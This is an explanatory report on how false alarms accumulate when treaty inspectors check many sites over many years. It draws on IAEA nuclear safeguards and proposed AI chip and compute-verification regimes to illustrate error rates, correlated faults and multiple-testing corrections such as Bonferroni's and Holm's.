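# Accumulating false alarms across many monitored sites and years of treaty verification

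## What treaty verification checks, and how false alarms arise

Treaty verification checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Usually each party declares what it has and what it does, and an inspectorate compares those declarations with records and its own measurements. Instruments err, machines break and clerks mistype, so some comparisons will falsely indicate a violation. A regime that makes thousands of comparisons, at many sites and over many years, will keep producing these false alarms even if every party complies, so its designers have to decide beforehand how many to accept.

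Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency keeps accounts of their nuclear material, inspects their plants, monitors some plants by remote camera and analyses dust from surfaces inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that writers on AI treaties often take the agency as their model.

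### What an AI treaty would check

Most proposals for AI treaties focus on hardware, because building a leading AI system takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips. One detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each party would file a register of the chips in these clusters,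 giving their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty body certified their destruction.

A chip register gives inspectors locations and counts to compare with what they find. They can count the chips in person or direct a staff member with a video camera through the site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes a newer technique, in which a trusted server at a known location times a chip's reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

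Seals provide a simpler check, showing whether anyone has opened or moved something since the last visit. The counterparts for AI would be tamper-proof cameras and server enclosures. Someone still has to design and manufacture these enclosures, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

Declared workloads are harder to check. The operator states which jobs its chips ran, such as training a particular model on particular data. Inspectors could rerun part of a job on machines they trust and see whether the results match. They could also add up the computing that all the declared jobs should have needed and compare the total with an estimate from the site's power meters, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The final category is site reports, the regular statements of how much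 computing a facility has used.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include some reporting of computing use. Only three include rerunning declared workloads.

No treaty of this kind is in force as of December 2026, and the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues regard as indispensable to one, have not got further than talks. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026), although they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they saw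 a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this covers chip counts or data center inspections.

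### One check in numbers

From here on, a *check* is one comparison of a measurement or record with what a party declared. Its result is either "consistent" or "alarm". A *false alarm* is an alarm for a party that was complying.

Suppose a data center declares that it drew an average of 10 megawatts in March, which by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. Inspectors have their own meter on the supply line. Its errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 megawatts, so about two-thirds of readings are within 0.1 megawatts of the true value. (The figures are invented, and a real meter may be more or less accurate.) The inspectors raise an alarm if the reading exceeds the declaration by more than some threshold.

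With the threshold at 0.233 megawatts, a reading must exceed 10.233 megawatts to raise an alarm. If the declaration is true, that requires an upward error of more than 2.33 standard deviations, which occurs 1% of the time under a normal distribution. The chance that one check raises an alarm when there is no violation is called the *false-alarm probability*, written α, and here it is 1%.

Now suppose the operator is running an undeclared job that draws another 0.3 megawatts. The readings centre on 10.3 megawatts, and 75% of them fall above the threshold. That percentage is the *detection probability*, the chance that a check raises an alarm when there is a given violation. With the same meter and threshold, it is 9% for a hidden job of 0.1 megawatts and over 99% for one of 0.5 megawatts, so a detection probability is incomplete unless the violation is specified.

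In symbols, with threshold T, hidden draw d, standard deviation σ and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, α = 1 − Φ(T/σ) and the detection probability is 1 − Φ((T − d)/σ). T appears in both expressions, so a change in the threshold moves both probabilities in the same direction:

| Threshold above declaration (MW) | False-alarm probability α | Detection probability for a hidden 0.3 MW | Chance of missing it |
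|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.233 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

An inspectorate can nearly eliminate false alarms by raising the threshold to 0.4 megawatts, but it will then miss this violation five times in six. No threshold gives both a very low α and a very high detection probability with this meter. A more precise meter can achieve both, so much of the argument over false alarms in a treaty is really about who pays for better instruments. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 megawatts while keeping α at 1% reduces the chance of missing the hidden 0.3 megawatts to about one in ten thousand.

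An alarm alone doesn't show how far a reading exceeded the threshold. The *p-value* retains that information. It is the chance, if there is no violation, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A reading of 10.25 megawatts has a p-value of 0.006, and one of 10.15 megawatts has a p-value of 0.067. With α at 1%, an alarm is a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is calculated by assuming the operator is innocent, so it can't be the probability of innocence, though people often misread it that way. That probability also depends on how many operators cheat, which a power meter doesn't measure.

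Inspectors rarely look at everything, which lowers the detection probability further. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this probability as the combined chance that inspectors select a falsified item and that their measurement then identifies it as false. If they read the meter at only half of the sites, chosen at random, the 75% above becomes 37.5% for any one site.

### Innocent causes

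Measurement noise is the only source of false alarms in the power example, and the only one that the threshold was chosen to control. Within this noise, the IAEA separates random error, which differs from one measurement to the next and averages out, from systematic error, which stays the same over a series of measurements and does not average out. If a meter at an honest site reads 0.1 megawatts too high, α is 9% instead of 1% every month until someone recalibrates the meter.

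Hardware failures and accidents also cause false alarms. If staff throw away a dead chip, the next count comes up one short. That is a mismatch with the register, because broken chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction, even though nobody has gained any computing power. Cameras lose power, and a careless technician can crack a seal. Seal checks give a yes-or-no result, with no normal distribution of errors to calculate from, so their false-alarm probability has to be estimated from experience. The IAEA notes that calculations often assume a mistake rate of zero for such tests, for simplicity. That assumption may do little harm for a sample of a few dozen seals, but it seems poor for a system meant to run for years at hundreds of sites.

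Clerical errors, such as two swapped digits in a serial number or a transfer entered in the wrong month, also cause false alarms. The IAEA sensibly leaves transcription mistakes out of its estimates of measurement error, but this means that an α calculated from instrument errors alone will be lower than the actual false alarm rate. For counting purposes, it is useful to treat alarms caused by clerical errors as false, because the operator hid no chip and ran no forbidden job. Filing a wrong serial number is still arguably a legal breach of the treaty, since the draft by Scher and colleagues calls for an accurate register.

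Software faults may be the most awkward cause of false alarms for AI. A reporting tool can count the same job twice. A congested network slows a chip's reply and makes the chip look farther away than it is. Rerunning a workload is also difficult because the same model given the same input does not always produce exactly the same output. This is partly because chips can add up rounded numbers in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues treat controlling this non-determinism as one of the problems that verification has to solve. How often such checks raise false alarms in practice has to be measured.

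Inspectors can also cause false alarms by contaminating what they test. When IAEA teams swipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, they may first swipe their own hands and clothing so that the laboratory can recognise particles that came from the team. Inspectors who bring a laptop or test device into a data center could need to take a similar precaution.

### Flag, anomaly, accusation

The word "alarm" can mean three things: the raw flag that a single check produces, before anyone has investigated it; an anomaly, which is a mismatch still unexplained after inspectors have reviewed the data and questioned the operator; or a public accusation by a government or the treaty body that a party has violated the treaty. A regime could work well with fifty flags a year if all of them were explained within weeks, but fifty accusations a year would probably destroy it. In this report, "alarm"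 on its own always means the raw flag.

The IAEA uses similar terms. A *discrepancy* is an inconsistency in an operator's records, or between those records and what the state reported or the inspectors observed. Many turn out to have what the agency calls "innocent causes". The agency sends the state an inspection statement, usually within 60 days, that lists the discrepancies found and whether they have been resolved. An *anomaly* is more serious. It is an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of safeguarded items. An inconsistency that remains unresolved after follow-up can become an anomaly. The agency's Board of Governors decides whether to accuse a state, and the IAEA's statute gives it powers to act on possible non-compliance.

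Under this scheme, a statistically significant difference in a plant's material inventory skips the usual discrepancy stage and immediately counts as a *possible* anomaly. Setting the threshold for significance too low would therefore fill this more serious category with false alarms.

### The IAEA's one percent

At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, accountants take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the closing stock. The remainder is the inventory difference, or *material unaccounted for*. It is almost never exactly zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The agency estimates the standard deviation of the remainder and checks whether the observed value is too far from zero for measurement error to explain.

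For this kind of test, the IAEA defines the false-alarm probability, α, as the probability that the statistical analysis indicates missing material when no diversion has occurred. Analysts choose α before they run the test, "to minimize the number of discrepancies or false anomalies that must be investigated", and generally set it to a small value; the agency's example is 1%. The glossary's entry on type I errors, the statistical term for false alarms, also uses 1% but describes the error as concluding that material has been lost when none has. The two definitions give different results when material is lost by accident, for example in an unrecorded spill. An alarm over the spill is false if the test is for diversion and correct if the test is for loss. A treaty on AI chips would have to settle whether an alarm is false when chips have gone missing through carelessness.

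In practice, the IAEA typically sets its limits at two or three standard deviations on either side of zero, depending on the false-alarm probability (α) it wants. Two standard deviations give an α of about 4.6% and three give about 0.3%, so the glossary's 1% falls between the two.

The agency's planning figures for detection are far less strict. When deciding how many items to sample, it commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. At the lowest level, planners accept an 80% chance of missing something in one round of sampling while holding false alarms near 1%, presumably because they count on other checks to catch it. False alarms have no such built-in remedy, and someone has to investigate them.

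The false-alarm probability has been among the formal aims of safeguards for decades. The model agreement for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty aimed at timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and at deterrence through the risk of early detection, but it did not quantify these aims. That task went to the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the group identified four quantities to specify: the significant quantity of material, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The group called them detection goals and submitted estimates in 1977. The agency accepted the values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, and explicitly not as requirements. The 1%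 false-alarm probability in the agency's current glossary is also only an example, and it applies to each statistical test separately and does not limit the total number of false alarms from all the tests in a year.

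## How a small false-alarm rate adds up over sites and years

From here on, this report uses an invented agreement, the *example treaty*, to show how many false alarms a whole regime produces. The treaty covers 200 data centers, each of which files one report a month for ten years, for a total of 200 × 12 × 10 = 24,000 site-reports. Inspectors make one check on each report, such as comparing the declared power with a meter reading, and α is 1% to begin with. Every party complies throughout, so every alarm is false.

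Two hundred sites is a guess, but a reasonable one by arms control standards. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Verification of START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. For AI, the number of sites would depend partly on the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have parties move their chips into monitored data centers. If this left fewer sites to monitor, there would be fewer site-reports.

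### The two formulas

Number the checks from 1 to m, and write α<sub>i</sub> for the false-alarm probability of check i. Score each check 1 if it raises a false alarm and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average score of check i is α<sub>i</sub>. The number of false alarms, N, is the sum of the scores. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, and therefore

E[N] = α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>m</sub>.

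This is the *expected number of false alarms*. If all the checks have the same α, it is mα. For the example treaty, that is 24,000 × 0.01 = 240, or two a month for ten years.

False-alarm rates can be added even when the checks differ. Suppose inspectors check three things in each site-report: the power reading at an α of 1%, the chip count at 0.5%, and twenty seals at 0.1% each. These add up to 3.5% per report, so the treaty now produces 840 false alarms instead of 240. The seals contribute more than half of the total, even though each seal has the smallest α.

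The chance of at least one false alarm needs an extra assumption, that the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. Each check then stays quiet with probability 1 − α, all m of them stay quiet with probability (1 − α)<sup>m</sup>, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)<sup>m</sup>. At an α of 1%:

| Checks included | m | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
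|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one year | 12 | 0.12 | 11.4% |
| One site, ten years | 120 | 1.2 | 70.1% |
| All sites, one month | 200 | 2 | 86.6% |
| All sites, one year | 2,400 | 24 | over 99.999% |
| All sites, ten years | 24,000 | 240 | over 99.999% |

The chance passes one half at the 69th site-report, about ten days into the treaty if the reports arrive evenly.

In the first row, the expected number of false alarms and the chance of at least one are nearly equal. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007), in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries*, credit the statistician John Tukey with noting in 1953 that the two are almost indistinguishable when both are small, and that the chance of at least one can never exceed the expected number. For a whole treaty, the expected number is the more useful figure. Halving α to 0.5% halves it from 24 to 12 a year, which matters a great deal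 to investigators, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a year stays above 99.99%.

Limiting the expected number of false alarms to one in ten years would require an α of 1/24,000, or about 0.00004. Even then, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. For the power meter in the earlier example, this α would put the threshold at about 0.39 megawatts, and a single check would miss a hidden 0.3-megawatt job more than 80% of the time.

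### How much the count varies

The number of false alarms will vary from month to month around the average of two. When there are many independent checks, each with a small α, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k false alarms is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!, and the standard deviation is √λ. Clarke and Hall (2009), in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence*, state that the count becomes Poisson in the limit as the number of tests grows while the expected number of false alarms stays fixed.

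For the full ten years, λ is 240 and the standard deviation is about 15, so the total has about a 95% chance of falling between roughly 210 and 270. That range is narrow enough to plan a budget around. Monthly counts vary much more relative to their average. With λ at 2, a month has a 13.5% chance of no false alarms and a 5.3% chance of five or more. Even if nothing about the sites or the meters changes, 120 months should include about sixteen with no false alarms and about six with at least five. Somebody will probably demand an explanation for each of those six months, but they will be due to chance.

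### Checks on single chips

Suppose each site-report also includes a sample of 1,000 chips, and inspectors compare each chip's serial number and location with the register. This adds 24 million chip checks to the site checks over ten years. An error rate of one in a million would still produce 24 false alarms in that time, and a rate of one in ten thousand would produce 2,400, or 20 a month.

A false-alarm rate of one in a million is hard to achieve in any process in which people type serial numbers or replace broken hardware. The rate is also easy to misjudge, because inspectors at a single site would hardly ever see an error. A site that submits 1,000 chips a month for ten years makes 120,000 chip checks, and at this rate it has an 89% chance of never producing a false alarm. Its staff could therefore report no errors in ten years, even if the treaty body receives a false alarm from some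 site every five months on average.

### The scale of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA already checks as many seals in one year as the example treaty produces site-reports in ten. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, the agency carried out 3,155 verification activities that year, which took 14,777 days in the field, and visited more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. It also verified about 25,800 seals and had 1,359 cameras operating or ready for use. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and more than 24,000 seals.

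If seal checks had a false-alarm rate (α) of 1%, the 2024 checks would have produced about 258 false alarms. The 1% rate is only for illustration, and the agency's real rate may be far lower. An average verification activity took 4.7 days in the field. If every false alarm led to one more visit of that length, inspectors would spend about 1,200 days a year, or 8% of their field time, on false alarms from seals alone.

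Automatic monitoring adds checks much faster than inspections do. In 2024 the IAEA remotely collected 1,927 streams of data from unattended instruments at 167 facilities. Software that compared each stream with its expected pattern once a day would make about 703,000 comparisons a year. An α of 1%, tolerable for an annual stock-taking, would then produce an average of 19 false alarms a day. The example treaty would have the same problem if it switched from monthly to daily power checks, with 730,000 checks over ten years and, at an unchanged α, 7,300 false alarms. A treaty that specifies α but not how often inspectors check therefore does not determine how many false alarms to expect.

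The number of sites may also grow. The IAEA reported that the nuclear material and facilities under its safeguards continued to increase in 2024. If the example treaty started with 200 data centers and that number grew 10% a year, it would produce about 38,000 site-reports and 380 false alarms in total.

### When false alarms share a cause

The assumption that checks are independent is convenient but often wrong, because data centers use the same brands of meter, run the same reporting software and have the same inspectors. One mistake can therefore affect many checks.

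The expected number of false alarms doesn't change when checks depend on each other. Adding the α's doesn't require independence, and Gordon and colleagues use the same argument to prove that a limit on the expected number holds under any form of dependence. In the extreme case, all 200 sites raise false alarms together in one month out of a hundred and none in the other 99. Each check still has an α of 1%, and the average is still two false alarms a month. But the chance of at least one in a given month is 1%, while the formula 1 − (1 − α)<sup>m</sup> gives 87%, so the formula can be badly wrong when checks are dependent.

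Shared calibration is a milder and more likely case. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues model systematic error as an error that all measurements in an inspection period share and that changes with each recalibration. Suppose the example treaty's inspectors calibrate all 200 power meters every month against one reference instrument, which contributes half of the variance in the readings. The total standard deviation is still 0.1 megawatts and α is still 1%.

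In a month when the reference is exact, the 200 sites produce 0.1 false alarms on average. If the reference makes every meter read 0.14 megawatts too high, which is two standard deviations of the shared error, they produce about 20. Upward errors at least that large will occur in two or three of the 120 months. About 69% of months will have no false alarms, compared with 13% when the meters are independent.

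The effect on the spread has a simple formula. If r is the correlation between the alarms of any two checks, the variance of the count is

mα(1 − α)[1 + (m − 1)r].

In the calibration example, a correlation of 0.5 between two readings becomes a correlation of about 0.12 between two alarms. Even this weak correlation matters because the formula multiplies it by 199, which raises the standard deviation of the monthly count from 1.4 to about 7. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, made the same point about genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes on a few samples: the expected number of false findings is easy to obtain, but a variance formula that assumes independence is inadequate. Gordon and colleagues simulated a study of 1,255 genes, 125 of which really differed between two groups. A correlation of 0.4 between genes made the standard deviation of the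 number of findings about five times larger. Their count includes true findings as well as false ones, but the size of the effect is similar.

Clarke and Hall model a sequence of tests in which each test shares some random disturbances with its neighbours. If very large disturbances are extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution, a test crosses a high threshold only when several moderate disturbances coincide. They no longer coincide at the next test, so the clusters of false alarms fade as the threshold rises and the count is again close to Poisson. If very large disturbances are more common, a single one can push several consecutive tests over the threshold, and the clusters remain even at high thresholds. The first case probably applies to something like a heat wave that disturbs the meters at a few neighbouring sites, but not to a calibration error that all 200 sites share.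 Even where it applies, some clustering may remain, because 2.33 standard deviations is not a very high threshold.

A software fault is the clearest example of a single large disturbance. Suppose that in the fifth year the manufacturer of the power meters sends out a faulty firmware update, and 160 of the 200 sites raise an alarm within a week. At the usual rate of two a month, that many alarms would take six years and eight months to accumulate.

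The week of 160 alarms is in some ways easier to handle. If staff can investigate five alarms a month, treating each one separately would take 32 months, but engineers who find the fault can explain all 160 together. The timing also suggests innocence, since operators in many countries are unlikely to start cheating in the same week. In the meantime, though, the power check is useless at most of the sites. An operator who began a hidden job that week could blame the alarm on the same fault, so inspectors would have to correct the readings and repeat all 160 checks before closing the matter. When alarms arrive two a month, operators don't have this excuse, but each alarm needs its own investigation and most will turn out to be noise.

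Faults of this kind also make the ten-year average a poor forecast. Suppose half of the 1% comes from ordinary noise and half from faulty updates. Each faulty update causes false alarms at 160 sites, and there is a 1-in-160 chance of one in any month. The expected number of false alarms is still about 240, but a count close to that is very unlikely. There is a 47% chance of no faulty update in ten years, which leaves about 120 false alarms, a 36% chance of exactly one, which gives about 280, and a 17% chance of two or more, which gives about 440 or more.

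Alarms can also cluster at one site over time. If nobody records a discarded chip, the count will disagree with the register every month until someone corrects the entry. Suppose such a mistake begins at any given site with a probability of 1 in 600 each month and lasts for six months. The average α is again 1% and the treaty still has 240 false alarms, but they come from only 40 mistakes. About 36 of the 200 sites would have at least one false alarm during the treaty, compared with about 140 if the checks were independent, and most of the 36 would have at least six. To an outsider, these sites would look like repeat violators. It would help to state in the treaty whether six alarms from one uncorrected entry count as six or as one.

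Inspectors can sometimes see a shared error in the data. A bad reference instrument, for example, shifts all 200 readings together, so their middle shifts too. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) build a general method on this idea in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*. They estimate the distribution of results from innocent tests instead of taking it from theory, and they prove that knowing this distribution exactly would be enough to limit the share of false findings, whatever the dependence between tests. Their estimate needs at least three measurements for each test. Treaty inspectors would face a further difficulty that geneticists don't, because a state that operates more than half of the sites could shift the middle of the readings by under-declaring a little everywhere.

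### Which states receive the alarms

False alarms fall on states in proportion to their checks. Let one state have 120 of the 200 data centers, a second have 50, and six small states have five each. All of them comply, and all their checks are independent with an α of 1%:

| State | Sites | False alarms in ten years | Per year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 120 | 144 | 14.4 | about 1 in 2 million |
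| Second | 50 | 60 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Each small state | 5 | 6 | 0.6 | 55% |

The largest state receives 60% of the false alarms and will practically never have a year without one, while a small state will have none in most years. If a newspaper printed the yearly totals, the largest state would look like the main suspect only because of its size. Shared faults can make this worse. If only that state's operators had installed the faulty firmware, the alarms would come from its sites alone, and it could no longer defend itself by arguing that many countries wouldn't start cheating in the same week.

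The largest state's diplomats might ask for equal numbers of alarms instead of equal treatment of sites. To cut that state's false alarms from 144 to six, the same number as a small state, inspectors would have to lower its α to 0.04%. The power meter's chance of detecting a hidden 0.3-megawatt job in one check would then drop from 75% to 37%, in the country with the most data centers to hide it in. Using the same α at every site seems easier to defend, provided the treaty body publishes alarms as a rate per site.

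Rates also have a weakness: they fluctuate more when a state has few sites. All the states in the table have the same expected rate of 0.12 false alarms per site per year. If a small state has two false alarms in one year, its rate is 0.4, more than three times as high. Each small state has a 12% chance of two or more in a given year, so in 54% of years at least one of the six will have two or more, and it will probably have the highest rate of any state in the treaty.

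## Limiting the chance of any false alarm

With α at 1% and every state complying, the example treaty averages 24 false alarms a year. Governments that want to avoid even one false alarm could ask for an α so small that there will probably be none. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of checks the *family-wise error rate*. The *family* is the set of checks that the limit covers, such as all checks on one state in one year.

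As Tukey observed, the family-wise rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm, can never exceed the expected number of false alarms. Limiting the expected number to 0.05 therefore also keeps the rate at or below 5%. But limiting the rate doesn't keep the expected number equally low when false alarms share a cause. If the only source is a faulty firmware update that has a 5% chance of occurring in any year and sets off alarms at 160 sites, the family-wise rate for a year is 5%, but the expected number is eight. Whoever hires the investigators will care about the expected number, even though diplomats who fear an incident will care about the rate.

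A limit on the family-wise rate is only useful if it still holds when somebody cheats. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls this strong control, as opposed to weak control, which holds only when everyone is innocent. Suppose inspectors raise no alarms in a month unless one reading is so extreme that 200 innocent sites would produce it only 5% of the time. Once they see such a reading, they check all the other sites at an α of 1%. If everyone complies, the chance of a false alarm that month is 5%, but if one operator cheats blatantly, the other 199 sites will have about two false alarms on average. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2023), in *The Online Closure Principle*, consider weak control of limited practical use. In a treaty, it would fail to protect honest states from false alarms just when another state's violation had raised tensions.

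Even strong control at 5% doesn't make each alarm 95% likely to be correct, because if every party complies, every alarm is false.

### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

Let L be the limit on the family-wise rate, say 5%, and m the number of checks in the family. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. For false alarms, this *union bound* is

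P(at least one false alarm) ≤ α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>m</sub>.

If every check has an α of L/m, the right-hand side is m × L/m = L. Bonferroni's rule is therefore to raise an alarm only when the p-value is at most L/m. For all 24,000 site-reports, the threshold is 0.05/24,000, or about two in a million. The rule is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, though *Etymologia* (2015), a note on the origin of the term, attributes the correction to Olive Jean Dunn.

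Bonferroni's rule requires only that the p-values be valid, meaning that an innocent site has at most a 1% chance of a p-value below 0.01, and likewise for every other level. The checks can depend on each other in any way. The limit also holds when some sites are cheating, because a check on a cheating site can't raise a false alarm and so adds nothing to the sum. The sum is also the expected number of false alarms, so the rule limits that number to L as well.

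Because the rule is so general, it can be much stricter than necessary. If all 200 readings in a month always moved together, inspectors could use an α of 5% instead of 0.025% without exceeding the limit, but they would need to know about the dependence in advance.

Šidák's rule assumes that the checks are independent. Setting the earlier formula for at least one false alarm, 1 − (1 − α)<sup>m</sup>, equal to L gives

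α = 1 − (1 − L)<sup>1/m</sup>.

With L at 5%, this α is never more than 2.6% larger than Bonferroni's, however many checks there are. The chance of any false alarm can also exceed L under some kinds of dependence, roughly when an error that pushes one reading up pushes another down. That could happen if inspectors measured the power on one supply line and split the total between two sites. For a treaty, the gain seems too small to justify the extra assumption.

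Holm's rule works however the p-values depend on one another, and it never raises fewer alarms than Bonferroni's. Inspectors sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with L/m. If it is low enough, they raise an alarm and move to the next p-value, using thresholds of L/(m − 1), L/(m − 2) and so on until a p-value is too high. To see why the limit holds, suppose that m<sub>0</sub> of the checks are on complying sites. By the union bound, there is at least a 1 − L chance that all of their p-values exceed L/m<sub>0</sub>. In that case, the inspectors can have raised at most m − m<sub>0</sub> alarms before reaching the first of these p-values, so the threshold is still no higher than L/m<sub>0</sub> and the procedure stops there without a false alarm.

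The benefit is small when violations are rare. Even if inspectors caught 20 violators among the 200 sites in one month, the threshold for the rest would rise only from 0.00025 to 0.00028. Holm's rule also needs all the p-values at once. Tian and Ramdas (2020), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, note that rules based on sorting are hard to use when results arrive over time. The treaty's inspectors could therefore apply Holm's rule to each month's reports, but not to all ten years together.

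Another drawback is that Holm's rule doesn't limit the expected number of false alarms to L. Suppose L is 5% and there are two innocent checks, and whenever one p-value is below 2.5%, the other is between 2.5% and 5%. Holm's rule then raises two false alarms 5% of the time, so the expected number is 0.1. Bonferroni's rule raises only one in the same situation.

### What the limit costs in detection

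Suppose an operator hides a 0.4-megawatt job for one month. With the same power meter as before, the job shifts one report by four standard deviations, so a threshold of z standard deviations catches it with probability 1 − Φ(z − 4).

| What the parties accept over ten years | α per check | Threshold (standard deviations) | Threshold (MW) | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 expected false alarms | 1% | 2.33 | 0.233 | 95% |
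| One expected false alarm | 0.0042% | 3.93 | 0.393 | 53% |
| A 5% chance of any false alarm | 0.00021% | 4.60 | 0.460 | 27% |

Under the strictest limit, inspectors miss this violation nearly three times in four. Šidák's rule would raise the chance of detection only from 27.3% to 27.5%. Such a loss of detection is typical with so many checks. Lehmann and Romano (2005) warn in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* that with tens or hundreds of thousands of tests, conventional limits on the family-wise rate leave little chance of detecting any individual departure.

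A meter with half the error would let inspectors keep the alarm line at 0.23 megawatts and catch the hidden job more than 99.9% of the time, with still only a 5% chance of any false alarm in ten years.

If the job continues, inspectors can also improve their chance of detecting it by taking readings over several months. At the strictest threshold, twelve monthly checks have a 98% chance of catching the job at least once. If inspectors instead average three months of readings, the standard deviation falls to 0.058 megawatts and a single check of the average catches the job 99% of the time. However, averaging reduces only random error, and the operator gets three months of computing before the check.

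Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, developed this idea into a procedure that limits both the chance of any false alarm and the chance of any miss. Data accumulate separately for each experiment (here, each site) until they are clear enough to decide the case either way. The limits hold whatever the correlation between sites. But the procedure stops collecting data on a site once it reaches a decision, and inspectors would need to keep monitoring a data center after clearing it because it could still violate the treaty later.

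### Which checks belong to the family

The rules above take the family as given, and choosing it is the hardest conceptual problem with them. With L at 5% and Bonferroni's rule, the choice determines the chance of catching the same 0.4-megawatt job in one report:

| Family | Checks in the family | Threshold (standard deviations) | Detection probability | Expected false alarms, whole treaty, ten years |
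|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one year | 12 | 2.64 | 91% | 100 |
| One site, ten years | 120 | 3.34 | 74% | 10 |
| One small state (5 sites), one year | 60 | 3.14 | 80% | 4 |
| Largest state (120 sites), one year | 1,440 | 3.98 | 51% | 4 |
| All sites, one year | 2,400 | 4.10 | 46% | 0.5 |
| All sites, ten years | 24,000 | 4.60 | 27% | 0.05 |

(The figure of 4 is the total for all eight states when each state has its own family every year.)

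A limit per site and year mainly serves the operator, whose data center will have a false alarm about once in twenty years. The inspectorate still has ten a year to investigate. A limit per state and year gives each government at least a 95% chance of getting through any given year without a false alarm. If all sites are in one family, the guarantee is to the parties jointly. A yearly limit would suit an inspectorate that reports to them every year, and a ten-year limit would suit governments that think one false alarm could end the treaty.

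The state is probably the most natural family, because governments have to answer alarms and would suffer from a false accusation. But a meter reading 3.5 standard deviations above the declaration, which gives a p-value of 0.0002, would then be an alarm in a small state and not in the largest one, even though the meters and the excess power are identical. As happens when every state is given an equal number of alarms, the country with the most chips gets the least scrutiny per site.

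Scientists have the same problem deciding which tests to correct for together. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) describes a cancer drug trial that compared patients on ten characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, which is no longer significant at 5% after Bonferroni's correction for ten tests. A second group of researchers given only that variable could reasonably call the same result significant. Pawitan and Sjölander also point out that researchers who correct for all the tests in a paper can avoid the correction by splitting their results into several papers.

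Fields also differ in which comparisons they correct for. According to *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021), researchers who measure one outcome often correct for the several doses they compare. Genomics researchers using the same design usually correct for about 20,000 genes at a single dose and ignore the other comparisons.

Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, conclude that standard error-rate theory can't tell relevant corrections from irrelevant ones. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reply that no abstract rule could do so, because the right family of tests to correct together depends on the question and the consequences of errors. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition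 to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, calls the choice "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary". Treaty negotiators are in a better position than most scientists because they can set a binding rule for which tests to group. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar by expecting companies to state any correction, or the reason for having none, in the trial plan.

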